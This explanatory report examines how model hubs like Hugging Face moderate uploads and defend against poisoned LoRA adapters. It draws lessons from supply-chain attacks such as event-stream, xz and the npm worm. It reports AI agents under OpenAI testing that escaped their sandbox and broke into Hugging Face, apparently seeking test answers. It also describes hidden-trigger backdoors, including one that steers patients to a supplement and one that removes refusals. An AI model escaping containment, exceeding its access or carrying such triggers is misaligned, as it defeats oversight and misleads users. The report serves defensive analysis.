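Like Civitai, Hugging Face enforces its content rules largely by relying on what publishers declare and what other people report. The rules probably forbid the medical adapter with the hidden supplement recommendation, but staff would have no reason to examine it until somebody noticed the recommendation.

### What the policy bans

Hugging Face launched its hub without any public rules. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how it later added them. The first terms of service, from May 2021, barred misleading or unlawful uploads and let the company remove anything it found concerning. In August 2022 the company published a content policy with guidelines only for comments and discussions, and asked users for feedback on how to treat models and datasets. Since June 2023, a single set of rules has covered all of this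 content.

The policy separates restricted content, which clearly breaks the rules or the law, from content that staff may moderate in milder ways, such as limiting access. Restricted content is "subject to immediate action", according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* says this includes sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, and other people's private information. The policy also bans malicious code, cryptocurrency mining and manipulating likes, according to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. The imitation Privacy Filter probably broke at least two of these rules, since it had a password-stealing script and hundreds of suspicious likes.

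A hidden behavior can also break the rules. The August 2023 version of the rules, which Gorwa and Veale reproduce, banned "intentionally deceptive" content and content promoting scams or "pseudo-pharmaceuticals". An adapter that secretly steers patients toward one brand of supplement would be intentionally deceptive, and might also count as promoting a scam or pseudo-pharmaceutical. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content that creates new risks, so it can act on new kinds of harm that fit none of the categories.

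Before uploading a model, publishers must also take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, had warned Hugging Face that Australians were using models from the site to make such material, including images of real children. ConductAtlas describes the duty as applying to Australian users, but eSafety states that it applies to all account holders. Hugging Face must enforce the duty when it learns of a breach, or eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

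### Who reports, who decides and what can follow

To report a repository, a user opens a menu on its page, chooses a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes a description. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, so both the publisher and other downloaders can see the complaint. A malicious publisher who learns that someone has found a trigger could replace the file before staff examine it, although the repository's history would normally show the change.

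Copyright holders send a separate takedown notice by email. If the publisher disputes it with a valid counter-notice, the claimant has 14 business days to take legal action. In other cases, Hugging Face's team reviews the report and decides. A publisher who disagrees with the decision can complain to Hugging Face or take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body.

The table lists the policy's measures as quoted by ConductAtlas. It also includes restricting access, an option Hugging Face describes for models that its community considers high-risk.

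| Measure | What changes | Can people still download the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for changes | Staff ask the publisher to edit the content or add safeguards | Yes |
| Lower ranking | The model becomes less visible in places such as the trending list | Yes |
| "Not For All Audiences" label | Visitors see a warning and click to continue | Yes |
| Access by request | Users accept conditions and share their contact details | Yes, if they meet the conditions |
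| Disabling or removal | The repository's files become unavailable | No |
| Account suspension or termination | The publisher loses the account | Only if staff leave the files online |

Hugging Face staff often begin by asking for changes. After several reports about the content of one Space (a web page on the hub where visitors can run a model), an employee, no-mad, told its owner in *Illegal or restricted content* that the provider was responsible for keeping the content legal. The employee asked for safeguards and warned of further action if nothing changed.

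Hugging Face does not appear to publish totals for user reports, removals or account bans. It keeps a public log of takedown requests from governments and companies, which held ten entries in November 2023. In a July 2026 letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026), US Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company how many tools it had removed for generating nonconsensual intimate images. She set a deadline of August 20, but no reply seems to be public. Without published figures, outsiders can't tell how often a report leads to a removal or how long it takes.

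The log is also incomplete. In 2023 Hugging Face removed two models that generated singing in a synthetic version of Chinese President Xi Jinping's voice. Gorwa and Veale found a partly redacted request to remove one and no request for the other. Staff justified removing the first by citing the license of its underlying software, which banned political use, but similar models of President Biden were still online, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Hugging Face later attributed the request to the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure.

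### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face's first major dispute over a language model was about GPT-4chan. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained the open model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He let the chatbot post there more than 30,000 times, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face.

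A graduate student tried it four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One answer was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he didn't support the experiment. He was willing to leave the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors run it with a click. Staff later blocked access completely. The company had no content policy at the time, and the dispute seems to have prompted it to write one.

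The case was easy in one respect, because Kilcher had announced what the model was for and anyone could confirm it in a few minutes. By contrast, someone who tried the medical adapter with four random patient questions would have about a 0.4% chance of seeing the supplement recommendation if one question in 1,000 mentioned ringing in the ears.

### Adapters re-uploaded from Civitai

Civitai gave authors a short time to act before it deleted their models of real people in 2025. Users organized on Discord to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. An archive site then linked the deleted Civitai pages to the new copies, so people could find a particular model without searching Hugging Face, even if its repository had a vague name.

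In July 2025 the news site Transformer reviewed some of the most active uploaders, one of whom mentioned the archive project in their Hugging Face profile. None of those accounts had been banned when Transformer published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of the pages it had reviewed. The company replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and encouraged people to report such content.

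The policy already banned sexual content without the consent of the people shown, but a model of a person isn't a sexual image. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent the central value and applies it to how the site represents people's identities. On that reading, staff could have removed these models without waiting for proof that someone had made a sexual image.

Finding exact copies of files that Civitai deleted is easier than judging their content. If Civitai shared the files' hashes, Hugging Face could search for matches automatically. Changing a single number in an adapter would defeat the search, but many archivists want an unaltered copy.

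### Models advertised as "uncensored"

An "uncensored" language model is one retrained or edited to refuse fewer requests. Some people want one for violent fiction or security research, and others want instructions that the original model would withhold. Hugging Face's listed bans concern particular harms and don't include a low refusal rate.

Hugging Face has responded to at least some of these models with a label. An employee proposed it for a model from an account called UnfilteredAI (no-mad, *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*), and the model's page now shows a warning about sensitive content and a button to view the repository. Another employee proposed the same label for a different language model (lunarflu, *Add tag "not-for-all-audiences" (NSFW)*). Adults who see the label know what to expect and can choose whether to continue, but it doesn't restrict what the model can do.

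Counting these models is difficult because a search for "uncensored" finds only publishers who use the word.

Other hosts have different rules. Ollama, whose program runs models on home computers, offers models such as `llama2-uncensored` in its library. Alibaba runs ModelScope in China, where the law restricts political content much more tightly, so a model of Xi singing would probably be illegal there. GitHub bans projects that encourage people to use AI to make extremist propaganda or nonconsensual sexual images. It judges a project in context, including its settings and marketing, according to GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*.

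A publisher who advertises a model as uncensored at least warns users. An attacker could instead publish an adapter with a backdoor that removes refusals only after a secret phrase. The attacker would get the same uncensored behavior and could still describe the adapter on its model card as safe for children.

### Why models are hard to moderate

Gorwa and Veale identify two difficulties that a site for sharing photographs doesn't have.

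A model can contain content that nobody can see by opening the file. GPT-J, the base of GPT-4chan, has memorized at least 1% of its training data, and the right prompt can make it repeat passages. A model can also combine scattered facts into a profile of a private person that appeared nowhere in the data. The host usually doesn't have the training data, and might not foresee such a profile even if it did.

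The second is that a model has many uses. A host could judge it by its intended use, by misuse that has already happened, or by the uses its capabilities make likely. Gorwa and Veale compare these standards to the legal ideas of intent, knowledge and strict liability. The host would need different information about the medical adapter to apply each standard.

| Standard | What the host needs | What it would find for the medical adapter |
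|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The name, card and description | An adapter for answering medical questions |
| Misuse that has happened | A report or news of harm | Nothing, until somebody recognizes the recommendation |
| Likely use | Tests of what the adapter can do | The recommendation, if a tester asks about ringing in the ears and knows what to look for |

Intended use is the easiest standard for hosts to judge, but the attacker writes the description of that use. Acting on reports works for obvious faults, but not for a backdoor that users rarely or never notice. Only the third standard could catch a careful attacker before any harm, but it depends on behavioral tests, which often miss hidden triggers.

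Hugging Face struggles even with harms that anyone can produce on its own site. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined popular Spaces that generate media. A language model read the Spaces' source code and found checks on outputs in 3% of them and checks on prompts or uploaded images in none. The researchers also prompted nine leading image-editing models to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so.

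The researchers then put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error. Of 1,081 requests in a week, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. They call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for this purpose. It could also be too high, since someone who got an error may have reworded the request and been counted twice.

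Hugging Face reportedly answered that it couldn't technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. In an August 5 update, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce these images. Both claims may be true, because testing each app once is much easier than checking every request. But the prototype works because the testers know which prompt to try and can recognize a bad result, and with an unknown backdoor they wouldn't know what to try or what to look for.

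### Hosts, publishers and deployers

People who see a hub as a neutral host argue that the person who misuses a model is responsible. During the GPT-4chan dispute, one user objected that "a model is a tool". A host that removed every model with a possible harmful use would have to remove most capable models. In July 2026, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed an industry letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control once they release the weights, but asked for targeted safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*.

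eSafety takes the opposite view and compares hubs to app stores, as "gatekeepers" that control distribution. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) supports this for one kind of harm. It found that sexual AI video comes disproportionately from a small number of models, whose variants reach users mostly through a few sites. Action by those sites could therefore have a large effect. Hugging Face doesn't claim to be entirely neutral either. In Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company accepts that a host can amplify harm and has some responsibility for it.

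Other rules place duties on publishers, such as the one Hugging Face added for eSafety, or on users through license terms. Under the OpenRAIL licenses, which Hugging Face has promoted, people lose the right to use a model if they apply it to certain purposes, such as predicting criminality. These duties can influence careful people and give the host a reason to remove a model, but they do little against an anonymous attacker who lies about what an adapter does.

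The gatekeeper argument is weaker for hidden triggers than for deepfakes, because no gatekeeper can yet recognize the triggers. The contractor who puts the medical adapter on a clinic's website is better placed to test it, knowing which questions patients ask, which base model and template the site uses, and which brands the clinic would never recommend. Hugging Face is better placed to act after somebody finds a backdoor, since it can block the files for everyone and search for copies. It would be reasonable to expect the contractor to test the adapter and Hugging Face to respond to known backdoors.

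### Legal duties in the EU and the US

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act generally protects a host from liability for illegal uploads it doesn't know about. The host can lose that protection if it learns of an illegal upload and fails to act quickly. It must also let people report illegal content and must enforce its own terms proportionately. The strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale judged Hugging Face to be well below that threshold. According to Business Standard, it had more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators worldwide in 2026, but visitors without accounts can also count toward the threshold.

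The EU's AI Act fits hubs poorly because, as Gorwa and Veale point out, a hub is neither the developer nor the user of an uploaded model. It might count as a "distributor", but that classification would conflict with the legal protection for hosts. Regulators can still order takedowns under the EU's general product safety rules.

A more specific ban, which takes effect on December 2, 2026, covers AI systems that are designed to create sexual images of people without their consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. Bouchaud and Semenzin say the ban applies to developers and users, which leaves it unclear whether it also applies to a site that hosts such a system. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, has already referred their findings on Hugging Face to the European Commission and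 two French authorities.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of what its users upload. It doesn't protect hosts from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms that host users' content to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty covers the images, so it probably doesn't apply to an adapter that could generate them.

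None of these laws clearly requires a hub to test adapters for backdoors. A host that receives convincing evidence of one may have to act, particularly if the planted behavior is illegal. A lawyer might argue that the supplement recommendation is hidden advertising or consumer fraud, but the person reporting it would first have to show that the adapter makes it.

### After Nvidia's offer

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale should close in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers*. There is no sign that the content rules have changed since the announcement. ConductAtlas archived the policy on August 22 and had recorded no change by its October 21 capture.

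Nvidia has promised that developers will still be able to choose their own models, chips and cloud providers. Lilly (2026) reports in *It's Official* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also wrote that the company could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation. He didn't mention testing uploads for hidden behavior.

The US Justice Department is examining, in an antitrust investigation, whether the purchase would give Nvidia too much control over how AI models reach developers. The investigation may not lead to a lawsuit.

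### What a removal leaves behind

If someone proves that the medical adapter has a backdoor and Hugging Face disables the repository that day, new downloads will stop, but copies may already be in several other places.

| Where the adapter is | What happens after the removal |
|---|---|
| The contractor's servers, which download it every morning | It fails to load the next day, so the contractor finds out |
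| A saved copy on a home computer | It keeps working |
| An exact copy under another account | It stays online until staff find it, perhaps by its hash |
| MedChat-8B, a model that somebody merged it into | It stays online, and a search for the adapter's hash won't find it |
| Copies of MedChat-8B on other people's computers | They keep working, even if Hugging Face also removes MedChat-8B |

Hugging Face has no complete list of people to warn, because anyone can download most models without an account. Requiring users to request access does create a list, but the site gives their contact details to the repository's owner, who in this case is the attacker.

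A notice in place of the disabled files could still reach some people who have already downloaded the adapter. It could describe what the adapter does, give the trigger if that is safe to publish, and list the hashes of every affected version. Someone with a saved copy could identify it by its hash, and someone running MedChat-8B could ask about ringing in the ears and check whether the brand appears in the answer.

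## What package registries and browser-extension stores teach

Attackers exploited other kinds of shared software long before people shared adapters. Programmers download reusable code, called packages, from registries, and browser-extension stores distribute small programs that add features to a browser. In several well-known attacks, the malicious version came through an account or project that users already trusted. The same could happen with an adapter, but people discovered some of those attacks because of what the code did when it ran, and an adapter's weights would not reveal an attack in the same ways.

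### A project changes hands: event-stream

The event-stream package was popular on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. By 2018 its author, Dominic Tarr, owned 422 packages and had not released a regular update to event-stream in two years. According to *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* by Grander and Tal, an account called right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr gave it full publishing rights.

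On September 9, right9ctrl released a version of event-stream that also installed another package, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. The malicious code arrived on October 5 in an update to flatmap-stream, so anyone who then installed that version of event-stream got it too. It had about 8 million downloads, and 3,931 other packages used event-stream.

Very few of those downloads could do any harm. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the code worked only when the developers of Copay, a bitcoin wallet, built their app. It was encrypted, and the key was Copay's one-line description, "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet". Once inside the app, it stole the private keys of accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash.

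The description worked much like a backdoor's trigger. An investigator called maths22 found it by trying the descriptions of npm packages, as a tester might try phrases on an adapter. The right description turned scrambled data into a readable program, so maths22 could be sure of the match. But someone who types an adapter's trigger may see only a sensible-looking answer and not recognize that they have found it.

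The attack was discovered by accident, because its code used an outdated encryption function that caused a warning in a popular programming tool. A user reported the warning on October 29, another suspected an attack on November 20, and npm removed the package six days later. Grander and Tal think the attack would otherwise have gone unnoticed for a long time.

The medical adapter's publisher could also lose interest and hand the repository to a stranger who offers to help, and the stranger could then replace the weights with poisoned ones. The replacement would not trigger the same kind of warning, because weights don't call functions.

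### Two years of useful work: xz

The attacker who planted a backdoor in xz, compression software used in many Linux systems, first earned trust by doing real work. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), an account called Jia Tan sent its first contribution, which was harmless, in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fakes, complained that the unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and pressed him to share control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

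In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that would let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Jia Tan hid the malicious program in files that looked like test data. The project's notes already described many of its test files as having no better "source code" than the files themselves, so reviewers didn't expect to be able to read them. An altered build script, included in the released package but not in the public source code, unpacked the program.

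The developer Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, noticed that logins were using too much processor time, measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and traced the delay to xz. Freund published the warning 34 days after the first backdoored release, when the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux. This exposed far fewer computers than if it had reached the regular versions.

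An attacker could spend two years publishing good adapters in the same way. A weights file, like the xz test files, has no source code to read. The xz attacker also needed a build script, which people could read, but a poisoned adapter needs no such script because PEFT already supplies the calculation. It also wouldn't run slower than a clean adapter of the same size, because the number of multiplications depends only on the size of the matrices.

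### One stolen account leads to the next: the npm worm

In September 2025 a program called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by itself. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces it to the package `@ctrl/tinycolor`. The program searched developers' computers for access tokens and other credentials and sent them to the attacker. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, it then signed in to npm as the developer, added malicious code to their other packages and published them.

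The security company Socket disclosed the attack on September 15, according to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). Reports differ on how many packages were compromised. CISA gives more than 500, but SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions. CISA may have counted versions rather than packages, since CSA Singapore also reports only about 180 packages. None of these figures shows how many people installed a compromised package.

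A similar program could steal a publisher's Hugging Face upload token, download all of their adapters, merge a ready-made backdoor into each and upload them again. LoRATK showed that such merging takes no further training. But the poisoned weights couldn't spread the program to the next victim, because loading them runs no code. The program would have to spread through a script, a pickle file or an agent with permission to run commands.

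### A hijacked update: Cyberhaven

Cyberhaven sells software that prevents employees from leaking company data, and its Chrome extension had about 400,000 users. On December 24, 2024, an employee followed a link in an email that appeared to come from Google's extension store and gave an attacker's application permission to publish extensions. The attacker uploaded a malicious version of the extension, which passed the store's review.

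Chrome updates extensions automatically, so users received the malicious version without doing anything. Cyberhaven reported that this version was active for about a day and could steal login sessions from browsers that updated in that time. The company's security team discovered it late on December 25.

Adapters don't normally update themselves, but a user's software can download new versions automatically. The contractor's servers download the medical adapter every morning, so they would install a poisoned version within a day of its release.

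### Account names that someone else can register

An attacker may not need to steal an account if its owner has deleted it. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a study for the security group Unit 42, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then create models under the old names, and programs that requested those models by name would download the replacements.

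If the old model has disappeared, programs that use it stop working, which gives users some warning. The risk is harder to notice if the owner moved the model to another account before deleting the old account, because Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old account name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and users get the stranger's files without seeing an error.

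Saraf and Balassiano tested whether attackers could exploit abandoned Hugging Face account names through Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers run Hugging Face models. In each catalog they found models whose authors' accounts no longer existed, registered one of the names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to the researchers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the host machines. They also found thousands of code projects that used names open to this attack.

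Google now checks daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The underlying problem on Hugging Face still existed when the study came out in September 2025.

The base model's name is a second weak point for adapters. An adapter's configuration identifies its base model only by name, so an attacker who registered that name could supply a different base model without changing the adapter. Lineage records would also point to the attacker's model.

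### Files that change after people trust them

A publisher can replace a repository's files without transferring ownership. The two Mir2k models, for example, received their malicious templates days after upload. An attacker can also exploit the timing flaw in Diffusers by briefly changing a file and then restoring it, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Suppose the medical adapter's publisher uploads poisoned weights on Monday evening and restores the clean ones on Tuesday afternoon. The contractor's servers would download the poisoned version on Tuesday morning, but anyone who tested the adapter on Wednesday would get the clean one. The repository's history would normally show both changes, but few users read it, and it wouldn't show what the new weights did.

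### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An intruder inside the hub could in principle alter adapters without access to their publishers' accounts. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, which supplied the environment with software packages. They were apparently looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

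The agents broke into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that ran code when the company's servers processed it. They were in its production systems from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal datasets and credentials but "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean. Its later findings, as summarized in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, show that the agents reached a few source-code repositories and gained write access. Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes in the software it had released.

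The agents could have changed some things, but there is no sign that they altered hosted models. A Hugging Face employee also told Forlini that whenever the agents sent the cloud service a destructive command, they used a setting that only simulates the action, which makes tampering less likely.

Anyone who recorded an adapter's hash before July 9, when the agents' campaign began, can compare it with the current file's hash instead of relying entirely on Hugging Face's word. If the hashes match, the break-in didn't change that file. For an adapter with few users, perhaps nobody kept a copy or a hash.

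### Fixing the version

The simplest remedy for a changed file is to request one particular version. Each saved change to a repository, called a commit, has its own hash, and a user can give that hash in the loading command:

`from_pretrained("Author/ModelName", revision="abcdef1234567890")`

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning an adapter to a specific commit, and CISA gave similar advice to npm users after the worm. Pinning also protects against a stranger who takes over an abandoned name, because the stranger's repository won't contain that commit and loading will fail. Keeping a private copy also protects the user if the original disappears. The user has to pin the base model's version too.

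Users who pin ordinary software to one version stop receiving security updates. An adapter in safetensors format contains no code to update, so its users lose little by pinning it. The contractor should pin the medical adapter, which would stop the Monday-evening attack but would not remove a backdoor already in the chosen version.

### Two-factor login

A second login step makes it harder to take over a publisher's account with a stolen password. After the 2025 worm, GitHub announced stricter rules for npm, which it runs, in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. Developers who publish from their own computers would need two-factor login, and some access tokens would expire after seven days, according to The Hacker News (2025). Hugging Face now supports passkeys, which let people sign in with a fingerprint or security key, in place of a password or as a second step.

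These measures help, but they don't stop every takeover. Cyberhaven's employee had two-factor login, and the attacker bypassed it by getting the employee to approve an application. Upload tokens on model hubs have a similar weakness, because a script can use one without anyone signing in. Two-factor login also wouldn't have stopped right9ctrl or Jia Tan, because the projects' owners had given them access.

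### Signing

A digital signature lets a downloader check who approved a set of files, even if the files came from somewhere else. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing models. It works in three steps:

1. The tool calculates a hash of every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list, either with a private key or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an existing account such as an email address.
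3. The downloader's tool recalculates the hashes and checks the signature.

If the signature check succeeds, the files are exactly those that the holder of the key or account signed. Changing one number in an adapter would make the check fail. A downloader who knows whose signature to expect could detect files altered by an intruder on the hub or uploaded by a stranger who registered an abandoned name.

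The signature doesn't show how the model behaves, so an attacker can sign a poisoned adapter and the signature will still be valid. Liguori (2024) pointed out when the xz backdoor became public that the attacker evidently had access to the project's signing key. Socket's founder, Feross Aboukhadijeh, told Duo that the attack came from the person "legitimately authorized to publish" the software.

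A signature also stops applying when someone merges the adapter into a model, because the merged files have new hashes.

### Build provenance

Build provenance is a signed record of how a package was made, including the source code and automated process used. It can expose a package that someone built on a private computer and uploaded with a stolen password.

An attack in May 2026 showed the limits of provenance records. The attacker got malicious code into the automated process that publishes packages for TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, the code took a temporary publishing credential from the computer's memory. The attacker then used the credential to publish malicious packages whose provenance records were valid and named the correct source and process.

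CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that TanStack had no long-lived publishing token to steal and that every maintainer had two-factor login. The records correctly showed where the packages came from, but they couldn't show whether malicious code had run in the process that produced them.

A similar record for an adapter could list the training program, the base model and the hash of the training data. Like a cryptographic proof of correct training, it would reveal little about a backdoor unless the data were public.

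### Waiting before an update

Some security specialists recommend waiting before installing a new version so that others have time to find problems (*Dune-Inspired Malware Creating Supply Chain Havoc*). Waiting a day would have been enough to avoid the TanStack attack. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes and that an outside researcher noticed within twenty minutes.

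It would have been less useful in the older cases, because nobody publicly suspected an attack on event-stream until 46 days after the malicious update, and the xz backdoor took 34 days to find.

An adapter might need a much longer wait. In the earlier example with 200 users, each asking 50 questions, the expected number of reports about the supplement recommendation was 0.1. If those questions represent a month's use, the first report would take about ten months on average. Waiting wouldn't help if the behavior is triggered by a secret phrase that ordinary users never type.

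A short delay is still sensible for adapter repositories, since security companies may find malicious code or templates in that time.

### Permissions

Browser extensions have to declare the access they need, such as to particular websites or browsing history, and the browser blocks the rest. Chrome also asks users for approval when an update needs significantly broader access. The malicious Cyberhaven update could operate using the access users had already granted, so permissions limited the possible damage but didn't prevent the attack.

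An adapter has no comparable list. Its configuration names the matrices it changes, but this doesn't limit the subjects it can affect. The medical adapter changes matrices in every layer, and the model uses those matrices for every question, including ones unrelated to medicine. A publisher could declare that an adapter affects only medical answers, but PEFT can't enforce this.

Developers can put enforceable limits on the application around the model. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that network rules and access controls can enforce a boundary, while instructions to the model can't. If the clinic's chatbot can't run commands or contact outside servers, a backdoor can't make it steal data that way. These limits wouldn't stop the supplement recommendation, because the chatbot still has to give advice.

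### Review, and where the comparison fails

More than 30,000 packages appear on npm every day, and GitHub scans them all for malware. On a typical day, hundreds contain malicious code. A person confirms each detection before GitHub acts. GitHub notes that a false-alarm rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

This works because a reviewer can usually read the suspicious code and see what it does. An adapter offers much less to examine.

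| What a reviewer can examine | Code package | Browser extension | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable contents | Usually the source code | Usually the source code | Only numbers |
| Changes between versions | The lines that changed | The lines that changed | After retraining, nearly every number |
| Limits on what it can affect | The permissions of the program that uses it | Permissions that the browser enforces | None within the model's answers |

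Attackers hide malicious code too, as they did in an encrypted file in event-stream and in test files in xz. But hidden code usually needs a readable part to unpack it, and a registry can treat unreadable code as suspicious. A hub can't reject adapters for being unreadable, because all of them are.

Comparing versions is also much less informative. Retraining the medical adapter to correct one dosage mistake will probably change most of its 42 million numbers. Every number can also change without affecting the adapter's behavior, as in a disguised copy, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

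A reviewer can still use hashes to check a publisher's claim to have corrected only the model card, because the hash of the weights should be the same as before. If the weights have changed, the reviewer can give both versions the same questions and compare the answers, but this behavioral test may miss the trigger.

### Who has tried behavioral vetting

No large hub appears to test every uploaded adapter for hidden behavior. Socket has extended its scanning to Hugging Face, but Jiang's *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem* describes a search for malicious code in model files. A curated catalog may not test behavior either. On Vertex AI, for example, a green check mark means Google has verified that the model can run there.

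After the July break-in, Rohit Valia, chief executive of the AI security company Tumeryk, told Security Magazine that organizations should test open models for changes in behavior. He suggested using a trust score to confirm that nobody has altered a model and that it is safe. A hash is a better way to check for alterations because it detects any change to the file. A trust score can show that a model is safe only if the tests behind it work, and Valia's comment doesn't show that they do.

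### What testing each adapter might cost

No one seems to have published the cost of testing a hub's adapters this way, but a rough estimate suggests that computing wouldn't be the main obstacle. Suppose a hub gives an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model 1,000 questions about its task, once as written and once with each of 20 possible trigger phrases, for a total of 21,000 answers. If each answer is 200 tokens long and a graphics processor generates 2,000 tokens a second, the test takes 35 minutes.

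The table assumes that the processor costs $2 an hour and a human reviewer $50.

| Step | Average time per adapter | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the answers | 35 minutes of computing | $1.17 |
| Have another model judge them | 25 minutes of computing | $0.83 |
| Have a person spend an hour on each flagged adapter, if 1% are flagged | 36 seconds of work | $0.50 |

Testing this adapter costs $2.50 in total. Hugging Face gained about 2,500 public models a day in 2026. If all of them were adapters like this one, testing them would cost about $2.3 million a year. Adapters for larger base models would cost more to test, and someone would also have to write suitable questions for each task. An hour may not be enough for a reviewer to confirm a backdoor, since a strange answer could be an ordinary mistake.

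### What a pass would establish

A pass would mean that the judge found no serious problem in those answers. It would be good evidence against crude backdoors and ordinary faults, but much weaker against a carefully hidden trigger. If one medical question in 1,000 mentions ringing in the ears, 1,000 random questions have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Even then, the judge would have to recognize the supplement recommendation as a problem. A secret phrase unlike any of the 20 would probably go unnoticed, given how Lelle's detector performed on unfamiliar triggers.

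Attackers would also adapt. If the hub published its questions and phrases, attackers could check their adapters against them before uploading. If it kept them secret, attackers could still upload several versions from free accounts and see which ones passed.

A pass would apply only to the setup the hub tested. If the result included the commit hashes of the adapter and base model, a user could load exactly those versions.

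A small curated registry could vet adapters more thoroughly than a large hub. A hospital association, for example, could accept only adapters with published training data, have specialists read the data, retrain the adapters on its own computers, and sign the results. Users would have to trust the association instead of an unknown publisher, and the association could still miss a disguised trigger in the data. Its catalog would also be much smaller than Hugging Face's, because many publishers can't or won't release their data.
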